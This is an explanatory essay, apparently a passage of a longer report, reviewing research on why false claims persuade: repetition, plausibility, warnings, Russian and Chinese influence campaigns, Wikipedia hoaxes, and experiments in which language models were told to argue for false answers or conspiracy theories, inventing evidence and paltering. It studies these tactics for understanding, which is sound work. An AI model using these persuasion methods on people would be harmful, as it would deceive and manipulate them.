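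The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. McLennan favoured another explanation for his trivia experiments, that repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory. Rewording a claim without changing its meaning does not seem to weaken the effect.

The more often people read a statement, the truer it seems to them, but the gains diminish, and the second reading adds the most. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* reports this pattern from experiments in which people read trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, up to 27 times and judged its truth a week later.

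The effect also appears with real political headlines, not only with the trivia usually used in laboratory studies. Lyons (2023) analysed three nationally representative American surveys in which people rated headlines and saw half of them again about two weeks later. Repetition had the strongest effect on people over 60, particularly for false headlines, though the differences between age groups were quite small.

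### Repeating the absurd

A deceiver who repeats a claim may still need it to be plausible. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) had 409 people judge little-known trivia and statements that almost everyone knows to be false, such as "The earth is a perfect square". Seeing the trivia once beforehand made it more believable, but seeing the absurd statements beforehand had no detectable effect.

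They then tested 949 people on invented political headlines that had circulated as news during the 2016 American election. The headlines were far-fetched but possible, and seeing one once before made it seem slightly more accurate. This happened even when the headline clashed with the person's politics or had first appeared with a label saying fact-checkers disputed it.

Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, tried harder to find an effect on absurd claims. They showed 232 people statements such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" five times, then asked for ratings from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). Repetition moved the average from −43.57 to −41.21. To compare experiments with different rating scales, each gain can be expressed as a share of the distance from one end of the scale to the other:

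| Type of false claim | Earlier exposures | Gain as a share of the scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure trivia | 1 | 7.6% | Pennycook and colleagues |
| Invented political headlines | 1 | 4.0% | Pennycook and colleagues |
| Absurd statements | 1 | 0.4% | Pennycook and colleagues |
| Absurd statements | 5 | 2.4% | Lacassagne and colleagues |

The comparison is rough, but in these experiments repetition did most for the claims that were plausible to begin with.

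Not everyone agrees that absurd claims resist repetition. Lacassagne and colleagues describe a model, proposed by Fazio and colleagues in 2019, in which repetition raises private belief equally for every statement, but the increase doesn't always show in people's answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that people's belief in a statement follows a bell-shaped curve, that they answer "true" when their belief passes a threshold, and that repetition raises everyone's belief by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the average belief is exactly at the threshold, the share of people who answer "true" rises from 50% to 58%. If the average is two standard deviations below the threshold, the share rises from 2.3% to 3.6%. At three standard deviations below, it rises from 0.13% to 0.26%, an increase that an experiment with a few hundred people would be very unlikely to detect.

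The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to, since both expect little visible change for absurd claims and differ only on whether repetition has a hidden effect. The result from Lacassagne and colleagues gives some support to Fazio's model, because a finer scale and more exposures did reveal a small gain. They also report that only 53% of their participants rated the repeated statements higher, while 28% rated them lower and the rest showed no difference. The gains averaged 2.4 points with a standard deviation of about 8, so random variation alone would put many people below zero, and the split doesn't show that half the population is immune.

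A deceiver needs readers to believe the claim, and repetition alone seems unlikely to make them believe the absurd statements. After five exposures, the average rating of these statements was still 41 points below the middle of the scale, and each further exposure tends to add less.

Repetition does more for a far-fetched claim if a few people already accept it. Pennycook and colleagues found that 38 of 949 participants gave new invented headlines an average rating on the accurate side of the scale, and 73 did so for repeated ones. The second showing thus added 35 people, nearly as many as the 38 or so that a first showing to another 949 people would have added. Later showings would probably add fewer people, which favours finding new readers.

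### Readers who expect falsehoods

Warning people that some statements are false can weaken the effect of repetition. The fact-checking site StopFake reports an experiment by Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz in which a warning reduced the effect if people received it before they read the claims, but made no discernible difference afterwards.

Ye and colleagues recorded whether people had been warned before first reading the statements. Where they could tell, 163 measurements involved a warning and only 41 did not. People scrolling through a feed rarely get such a warning, so experiments may understate how much repetition affects them. The average effect of repetition was smaller with a warning (0.34 standard deviations) than without one (0.44). But the difference was not significant once Ye and colleagues had allowed for other features of the studies, so they did not confirm Jalbert's result overall.

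Asking people to judge truth on first reading reduces the effect of repetition more clearly. Across the studies that did this, the average effect fell to 0.10, which is not reliably different from zero. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* found the same pattern for news headlines. People who first rated how interesting the headlines were later judged them more accurate than new ones, but people who first rated their truthfulness did not. Ye and colleagues add that this protection seems to wear off after about two days.

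Repetition can also make a claim seem more fake, as the title of *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* indicates. People may therefore treat familiarity as evidence for whichever judgment they are asked to make. A reader wondering whether a familiar claim is a hoax may take its familiarity as a sign that it is.

### How absurd headlines help a subtler lie

A blatant falsehood may help a deceiver even if nobody believes it. In *Blatantly false news increases belief in news that is merely implausible*, Reed Orchinik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues report five experiments with 5,476 people. Participants who saw mostly outlandish headlines were more likely to believe unrelated headlines that were merely doubtful than participants who saw a more sensible mixture.

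Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* describes the five experiments. In one, people rated the believability of 60 hypothetical headlines that the researchers had written to be more or less implausible. In another, people judged whether real headlines checked by the fact-checking site Snopes were true. In two more, people simply read a long list of headlines and then judged a short list, which is closer to how they use social media. In the remaining one, people rated the plausibility of true and false headlines in random order. The effect appeared in all five, among both liberals and conservatives, and among people with both high and low scores on tests of reflective thinking.

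The researchers' explanation is that people judge plausibility by comparison. Suppose someone invents a story that the council forgot to insure Ostrey Bridge. Among ordinary local news, the story might strike a resident as odd. But if she has just read mostly posts about Napoleon building bridges out of glass or bridges swimming upstream at night, it sounds sensible. She rejects the absurd posts but still becomes easier to deceive, because they have lowered her standard for plausibility.

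This seems to contradict both the spot-check model and the finding by Rapp and colleagues that fantastic settings put readers on guard. The results may differ because a story or leaflet has a single author, so an absurd claim gives the reader a reason to distrust the rest. Orchinik's headlines were unrelated, so an absurd one gave readers no particular reason to distrust the next.

The contrast effect made doubtful headlines more believable whether they were true or false. If the resident also reads that the council did renew its insurance, the absurd posts may make that denial more believable, as much as they do the rumour. The participants were all Americans, and those in the outlandish groups saw implausible or false headlines between 58% and 80% of the time, which few people do in ordinary reading. Orchinik said the practical importance of the result depends on how much moderately implausible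 material is online.

Even so, this result is the best experimental reason to doubt that a deceiver must choose between crude and subtle falsehoods. But the crude falsehoods tested were blatant and had a clear meaning, so the result may not extend to gibberish.

### The firehose of falsehood

All these effects bear on an influential account of modern Russian propaganda, *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, which Paul and Matthews (2016) wrote for the research organisation RAND. They describe a style that they trace back at least to Russia's 2008 incursion into Georgia, and that goes against almost everything Delmer and Bittman taught. They say this propaganda sends out a large volume of messages through many channels, rapidly, continuously and repetitively, with no commitment to objective reality or consistency. Paul and Matthews argue that psychological research supports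 the persuasive power of volume, varied sources, speed and repetition.

Repetition has the strongest support. It raises belief in false claims about as much as in true ones, even when the wording changes. But the gains are small, shrink after the second exposure, and are tiny for claims that nearly everyone already rejects.

The evidence for volume is more mixed. Petty and Cacioppo's experiment with nine arguments suggests that quantity can impress people who don't care much about a subject, but those arguments came in a single message. Many messages from many sources may work differently, and none of the experiments in this group varied the number of sources or tested speed directly. Ye and colleagues found that what happens when people first meet a claim matters more than the conditions when they later judge it, which gives some reason to think that reaching readers first is an advantage.

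PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* describes an experiment in which students read statements and were told only afterwards what kind of author had written them. Students who learned that the author was a liar corrected their judgments, but those who learned that the author had no regard for the truth went on rating the repeated false statements as more true. Perhaps people treat a liar's statements as false but think a careless talker may be right by accident.

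Sensational style may also hurt a campaign less than it first appears to. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* reports that sensational wording made people doubt headlines at first, but that belief had recovered two weeks later. This resembles the delayed effect of the wartime propaganda film on soldiers.

Inconsistency has the least support. Ye and colleagues cite an argument by Udry and Barber that repetition helps a claim only if its meaning stays the same each time. If every post gives Ostrey Bridge a different date, readers become more familiar with the bridge but not with any one date. In McLennan's experiments, too, repeating part of a claim with new information gave the claim no advantage. A firehose that contradicts itself therefore loses much of the benefit of repetition. That may not matter to a deceiver who only wants to confuse people,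 but these experiments measured how much people believed or admired particular statements, so they don't show how well contradiction confuses people.

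## Experiments with language models as persuaders

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people tweets by Twitter users and by GPT-3 on subjects such as vaccines and the shape of the Earth. People recognised 92% of the human-written false tweets as false and 89% of GPT-3's, so the model's falsehoods deceived them slightly more often. GPT-3 had a bigger advantage with true tweets. People recognised 84% of its true tweets as true, compared with 72% of those written by humans. Newer models can also hold conversations, where their advantage over people is larger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI models changed people's opinions on British policy more than champion debaters did. Several of the newer experiments also counted the models' claims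 and how many were false, which earlier persuasion research seldom did.

### Packing a conversation with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people no model had tried to persuade.

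The researchers also randomly assigned each model one of eight sets of instructions. Some models told stories, some appealed to the listener's moral values, and some listened at length before arguing. Telling models to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and listening first were less effective than telling models only to be persuasive.

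The researchers then had GPT-4o extract all 466,769 fact-checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect among the experimental conditions. Tailoring the arguments to information about the listener added less than half a point.

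These results help define the "quality" of a deceptive text. In the arithmetic of reach and acceptance, a careful text was simply one that more readers accept. In these experiments, the most persuasive texts made the most checkable statements. A leaflet that gives the height of the arches, the name of the mason and the price of the toll would probably persuade more people than one with a stirring story about the flood. The results also make quality harder to separate from volume, because the models made more claims to each reader rather than sending messages to more readers. Similarly, Petty and Cacioppo found that nine arguments persuaded some people better than three.

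In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the role of text quantity more directly. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research, but the models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. A debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took 95 seconds, while the models produced 294 words in under a second.

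The researchers therefore limited the models to writing at roughly human length and speed. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The models then did exactly as well as the debaters, who by that point had practised for eight more hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Judging from the published figures, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, so the slowed-down models made 2.6 times as many. The unrestricted models made about three times as many claims as the slowed-down ones and had a 4.2-point advantage over them. If proportional increases in claims always had the same effect, the slowed-down models should have beaten the debaters by about 3.5 points, but they only tied. The debaters evidently had some other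 strength. Apart from containing more facts, the models' long, instant replies may also have left people less time to think of objections.

Hackenburg and colleagues give three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular reader, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The data don't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to a deceiver because only the first two require readers to pay attention to what the claims say.

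### What happens to accuracy

Most of the claims the models made in the 2025 experiments were true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each claim, and it rated 81% as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers had open models pick the reply that a second model predicted would be most persuasive, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and accuracy fell by 2.2.

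They also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be the most persuasive:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The most persuasive conversations contained roughly seven false claims and 15 true ones, compared with about one false claim and five true ones in an average conversation. Someone who checked three of those 22 claims at random would have only about a 30% chance of missing all seven falsehoods. The conversations persuaded people anyway, presumably because few participants checked anything.

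The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to use fabricated information made it no more persuasive than telling it to supply facts, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the researchers lean towards the view that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims, since a model that has to produce 25 relevant facts instead of five may run short of true ones.

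In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants felt they had learned a lot just as often from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

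These findings support the propagandists' preference for detailed, factual-sounding text, but give them little reason to care whether the details are true. The findings don't settle whether accurate claims make the false ones beside them more credible. Testing this would require keeping the number of claims the same while varying how many are false, which neither team did. Even the most persuasive conversations were about 70% accurate, so nobody knows how persuasive 22 false claims and no true ones would have been.

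### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Political opinions are a poor test of whether truth matters to persuasion, since true facts usually support both sides. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, studied conspiracy theories, where the facts mostly support one side. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which meant rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

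The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-checker rated the accuracy of the models' claims from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Average accuracy of claims (for / against) |
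|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.7 points | 12.1 points | 70 / 79 |
| Standard | 814 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 77 / 89 |
| Standard, true statements only | 818 | 4.8 points | 11.2 points | 90 / 91 |

When the model could lie, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them. The safeguards on the standard version made no detectable difference. Participants whose theory the model argued for rated its arguments as stronger, said they got more new information from it, and trusted AI more afterwards than participants whose theory it argued against. They had all chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued for the theory was also agreeing with them.

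A model allowed to invent anything still mixed its inventions with a good deal of truth. In the first experiment, the fact-checker gave a score below 40 to just under 20% of the model's claims in favor of the theories. That is close to the mixture Bittman recommended, though the researchers never asked the model to mix truth with falsehood.

Refutation did better at producing large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. Many people came to think a theory might have some truth to it after hearing lies, and a smaller number dropped one almost completely after hearing true arguments.

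Restricting the model to true statements more than halved its ability to promote the theories, for two reasons. First, in about 15% of the conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory. It often began by doing so, then brought in accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Second, in the rest, the model argued for the theory with weaker material. Costello and colleagues describe its effect there as 67% smaller than in the second experiment, but their averages imply that it raised belief by about 8 points, roughly two-thirds of the earlier effect. The conversations in which the model did not really argue for the theory account for a little under half of the overall loss.

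An 8-point effect is still substantial for a model restricted to true statements. The researchers conclude that the model was paltering, for example by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Allen and colleagues had found selected facts as persuasive as falsehoods, but here the model was less persuasive when it could not use falsehoods. The subject may explain the difference, because many true statements can make a policy look bad, but few can suggest that a particular secret plot took place.

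The experiments have weaknesses. People in the third experiment were on average about 11 years younger than those in the second, and they were not randomly assigned between the two. The age difference is unlikely to explain why the model became so much worse at arguing for theories, because its success in arguing against them hardly changed. The experiments also had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot, so some of the change in belief in both directions may reflect people going along with whatever they had just read. Most of the theories were dubious, but not all were certainly false.

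Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the model might have lied to them, and another copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. That is encouraging, but few people who read a false story outside a laboratory are later told that it may be false and given a personal rebuttal.

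### An adviser with a record

Each participant in those conspiracy experiments heard a single case for or against a theory, whereas Delmer's stations broadcast for months and earned their listeners' trust with accurate football results. The model in which accuracy builds trust predicted that confirmed truths would make a later falsehood more believable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested something very similar in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

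Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser instructed to argue for one answer. On the first four, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it disagreed with whatever answer the participant had given. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

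| Participants and feedback | Followed an adviser that had been right four times | Followed an adviser that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Sure of their answer and right, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure of their answer and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments, with 123 and 128 students, in which the adviser's last answer was right about half the time. The other two rows come from a third experiment with 420 students, half of whom received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. In that experiment, the last question was always the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who followed the adviser gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

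The closest match in these experiments to Delmer's "cover, dirt, cover, cover" was four true answers followed by a false one. When somebody confirmed that the earlier answers were true, two-thirds of students abandoned an answer they were sure of. The method didn't work without that feedback. Students then followed an adviser that had always been wrong at least as readily as one that had always been right (48% against 38%, a gap small enough to be chance). Telling the truth first may therefore not help a deceiver whose readers never learn which claims were true.

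Accuracy also seems to protect trust more than it builds it. In the fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants and some were GPT-5. People followed GPT-5 on the first disputed question 83% of the time, before it had any record. After four correct answers they followed it 90% of the time, which was not a significant rise. When it had been right only half the time, they followed it 55% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers "is lost rather than gained", though a closer comparison of similar questions suggested that a perfect record helped somewhat. This fits the trust model's result that one confirmed error did far more damage than another confirmed truth could repair.

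People followed human advisers only slightly more often when the advisers had a better record, 51% of the time after four correct answers and 45% after two. Many of these advisers didn't know the subject, and their explanations may have lost them the trust they had earned by being right.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a similar quiz in which people earned rewards for correct answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans with an incentive to persuade, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. Its influence faded over repeated exchanges, while the humans' influence did not. This too suggests that people trust a model at first and then trust it less.

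People who noticed an adviser's errors did not always act on them. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants whose adviser was always wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still took its advice on the last question. The safest reader in the trust model was one who suspected deliberate deception. After seeing four wrong answers in a row, these participants thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them.

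### True answers against false ones

Jones and colleagues also compared how persuasive advisers were when they argued for true and for false answers. They combined the first and last questions of all four experiments, leaving out those where the adviser's record would have distorted the comparison. When the AI disagreed with someone, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for a true answer and 71% of the time if it was arguing for a false one.

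Nearly all of that gap came from people who were sure of themselves. The researchers estimate that the truth had an advantage of about one percentage point with someone 50% confident in an answer, and about 17 points with someone 90% confident. As their confidence rose, people who were right became much harder to talk out of their answers, while people who were confidently wrong remained fairly easy to correct. Those who are sure and right probably know some of the reasons for their answer and can test an argument against them. The officer has no such knowledge of when Ostrey Bridge opened, so on this evidence an AI could talk her into 1898 about as easily as 1908.

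The advantage appeared only in conversation. When the third experiment replaced the conversation with the one-line hint, people accepted false answers as often as true ones. The hint contained no argument in which a knowledgeable reader could find fault.

Some falsehoods were also hard for the models to defend. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and asked on which day it would be half as big as on day 10. Models instructed to argue for day 5, rather than the correct day 9, gave up their position in 54% of conversations. Across all questions, models openly abandoned a false answer in 8% of conversations, and a true one in only one conversation out of 1,467. Trying to explain these false answers exposed them as wrong, as it did with the conspiracy theories that GPT-4o ended up refuting. Explaining a wrong opening date for a bridge would not expose it in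 this way, because the date contradicts nothing in the surrounding text.

When the models argued for a false answer, they rarely relied on half-truths alone. Another model labelled the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. It labelled 94% of the conversations where the AI defended a false answer as containing false statements, and 68% as containing misleading but technically true ones. When the AI defended a true answer, the figures were 7% and 5%. Human and AI advisers together misled people without stating a falsehood in only 51 conversations.

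Paltering may still be effective. The researchers had explicitly allowed false statements, and a physics question with one right answer leaves little room for selective facts. Misleading statements were associated with greater success, even after the researchers accounted for the other tactics in a conversation. Flattery was the only other tactic with such a link. Both links are correlations, and a model may well flatter people who are already being persuaded. The human coders who checked the labels also agreed less about what counted as misleading than about any other tactic, so the figures for misleading statements are the least certain in the study.

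The models sometimes made errors by accident. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 made a false statement in about 5% of the conversations where it argued for the truth, usually one wrong detail in an otherwise correct argument. Nearly half of these cases came from a question about which is smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth scaled down to match it. GPT-5 repeatedly gave Mount Everest's height at that scale as about 0.15 millimetres, when the correct figure is about 0.04. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for the truth, and their errors tended to be cruder. One wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall".

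### Limits that the experiments share

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money or course credit, and most of the studies screened out anyone who wasn't paying attention. They spent several minutes reading and answering replies, and the typical conversation in the 2026 debates lasted 14 minutes. Someone scrolling past an article spends far less time on it and may not see many of its facts.

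Conversation also adds to the effect. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a 200-word message by the same models instead of chatting. The conversations were 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, which implies that the written messages moved opinions by about 7 points. That smaller figure is the better guide to what a fake news story might do. Participants also heard only one side of the argument.

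Most of the measurements came within minutes of the conversation. Neither Costello and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues tested whether the new beliefs lasted beyond the session. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) questioned people again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The 2026 follow-up, with 2,782 people, came five to ten months later. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. This fading would matter little to a deceiver who needs the officer to sign a grant that afternoon, but one who wants the people of Ostrey to vote against their council next year would have to keep persuading them.

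## What real campaigns and hoaxes show

In the experiments, researchers gave participants the texts to read. Real deceivers have to find their own readers, and hardly anyone measures what those readers end up believing. Real campaigns therefore provide fairly good evidence of how far falsehoods spread, but poor evidence of whether they persuade readers.

### A true headline and its audience

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to estimate both reach and acceptance for links about Covid-19 vaccines that Americans saw on Facebook. They defined a link's impact as its exposure combined with its persuasive effect, which is the reach-times-acceptance model applied to real data.

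MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how researchers showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some from mainstream outlets and some known to be false, and measured how the headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Other people rated the same headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The only quality that reliably predicted the effect was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health. The researchers then used human ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated widely in the first three months of 2021, and combined each prediction with the link's view count on Facebook.

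CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, reports that headlines with false claims, such as that the vaccine contains microchips, lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. But links that fact-checkers had flagged as false received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Across Facebook's 233 million American users, flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an average of 0.05 points, while unflagged links that still cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

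A rough check gives a similar answer for the flagged links. They had about 0.037 views per user, which multiplied by 1.5 is a little under 0.06. At the published rate, they would have needed about 400 million views to match the unflagged links.

The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline said a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination and the authorities were investigating why. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all the flagged links. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a link on Facebook never open it. Allen gives another example in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). The most popular Facebook story before the 2020 election was a true report of military ballots found in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump. The headline left out that there were only nine ballots.

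These figures support only part of the propagandists' claim. A flagged falsehood did more damage per view than a misleading true story. The true stories did more damage overall because large newspapers already had many readers and fact-checkers had no false sentence to flag. Nothing in the study suggests that the *Tribune* meant to mislead anyone, so its headline was misinformation rather than disinformation. A deceiver who posted the same headline on an unknown website would have had almost no audience.

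The low reach of flagged links may also be partly due to Facebook's moderation. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) reports that the company removed some antivaccine content during the pandemic. The 0.3% share therefore does not show how far such material would have spread if Facebook had not intervened.

The estimate also assumes that a headline affects people the same way in a feed as in a survey, and it covers only links, leaving out posts that were just text, pictures or video. It is an estimate of intentions to get vaccinated rather than of vaccinations. A loss of 2.28 points among 233 million people would be about 5.3 million people, but the researchers roughly estimate that some 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical stories.

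### Hoaxes in an encyclopedia

In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted. Volunteers check most new articles within an hour, and they flagged 90% of these hoaxes within an hour of that check. About 8% survived for a day and 1% for more than a year. But a hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year.

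Most of these articles had few readers. Hoaxes that survived for at least a week had a median of three views a day, compared with 3.5 for real articles created at the same time. Twenty-four hoaxes had more than 10,000 views in total. Hoaxes with more daily readers tended to disappear a little sooner, as would be expected if each reader had an independent chance of spotting the hoax, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

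To find out what the successful hoaxes had in common, Kumar and colleagues picked the 301 that lasted at least a month with at least five views a day. They compared these with hoaxes that editors caught during the first check, with ordinary articles, and with real articles that editors had flagged by mistake.

| | Real articles | Lasting hoaxes | Hoaxes caught at the first check | Real articles flagged by mistake |
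|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 | 81 |
| Average share of plain text, as opposed to links, references and formatting | 58% | 71% | 92% | 81% |
| Median links to other Wikipedia articles | 12 | 11 | 0 | 3 |

The hoaxes that lasted looked more like Wikipedia articles than the failed ones did, and editors became suspicious of real articles that looked unusual. Appearance apparently influenced the editors a good deal, although they could also look up an author's history and search the web.

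Ordinary readers do less checking than that, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They paired 64 lasting hoaxes with 64 real articles of similar appearance and asked people online to pick the hoax in each pair without searching the web. People were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect the shorter article, but the hoax was usually the longer one. The hardest third of the hoaxes to spot were about 2.7 times as long as the easiest third.

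Content mattered too. People easily spotted an article called "Burger King Stunners", while the hardest hoaxes to spot were often elaborate biographies of people who had never existed. The researchers' software later found one about a popcorn entrepreneur named Steve Moertel, supposedly born in Cairo, that had been on Wikipedia for six years and eleven months.

This is good evidence that plausible falsehoods last longer than silly ones. It is weaker evidence for mixing in the truth, since the subjects of these articles were entirely invented and readers had nothing to compare Moertel with. Links to real articles may have made the hoaxes more believable, but Kumar and colleagues could not separate the effect of the links from that of everything else a careful hoaxer does. They point out that some hoaxes may have survived only because a volunteer was careless and hardly anyone visited afterwards.

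### Many poor posts or a few elaborate stories

State-linked campaigns allow a rough comparison between mass-produced and carefully made material. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026) investigated 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and found that 147 of them used AI tools, up from 41 the year before. It judged that most of the AI-made material was still low quality, that its makers had put quantity first, and that it had limited impact because real users engaged with it so little.

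The Chinese network that researchers call Spamouflage fits that description. Its accounts, some new and some hijacked, post on more than 50 platforms, and hardly anyone interacts with them except other Spamouflage accounts. In 2025 they posted at least 50 AI-generated cartoons that showed the EU as a subordinate of the United States. EEAS suggests that the constant posting can still create the impression that many people hold such views. That is possible, but accounts that interact mainly with each other have few outside readers who could form that impression. The network has also begun to use AI to make videos that impersonate Chinese dissidents. These videos may not need a large audience, because a smear can cause harm even if it reaches only the few people who know the victim.

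Doppelganger, a Russian operation, also uses low-effort material, but it relies on the credibility of real news outlets. It has set up copies of Ukrainian outlets' websites, and its social media accounts circulate cartoons and animated images. One of its themes is that financial aid to Ukraine is a waste. Readers who mistake a copy for the original trust it as they trust the real outlet, so the operators don't need to build trust themselves.

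Storm-1516, another pro-Russian operation, puts more work into each story. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, analysed 77 of its operations up to March 2025 and concluded that Storm-1516 mainly aimed to discredit the Ukrainian government, probably in the hope of ending Western aid. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, counts more than 190 invented stories since August 2023. In them, the operation accuses Western politicians of corruption, election fraud and sexual violence. Its videos often look like news reports and show forged documents and supposed witnesses. JD Vance, now the US vice president, repeated one of the stories. According to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, the operation usually picks a subject that people already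 argue about and invents an elaborate claim around it.

Storm-1516's method fits the part of Bittman's rule about "generally accepted views". The central claims of its stories are entirely false, and only the controversy around them is real. So even if these stories do better than Spamouflage's cartoons, they don't show that a text works better when it is mostly true.

They do seem to reach more people. EEAS estimates the audience of Storm-1516's content at 5,000 to 4 million views, and DFRLab, which investigates online influence operations, reported in July 2026 that the operation's stories about Armenia had reached millions of social media users. Yet EEAS also says that average viewers can easily tell that its AI-made videos are fake, and counts the operation among those with low impact. VIGINUM likewise describes videos of varying quality, some with amateur actors. The operation may therefore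 owe its advantage more to distribution than to craftsmanship. In 2025 it relied increasingly on contracted influencers, who already had followers. In the simulation by Menczer's group, fake accounts also gained more from winning real followers than from making their posts more appealing or more visible.

The contrast between the two approaches is also fading, because Storm-1516, which once put out a handful of elaborate stories a month, can now produce them in bulk. EEAS found that the operation's sources almost doubled their output in 2025 and that its five new networks contained 453 websites. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* adds that Microsoft's analysts counted more than 1,000 AI-made videos for the operation in the first three months of 2026.

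### Real news as a backdrop

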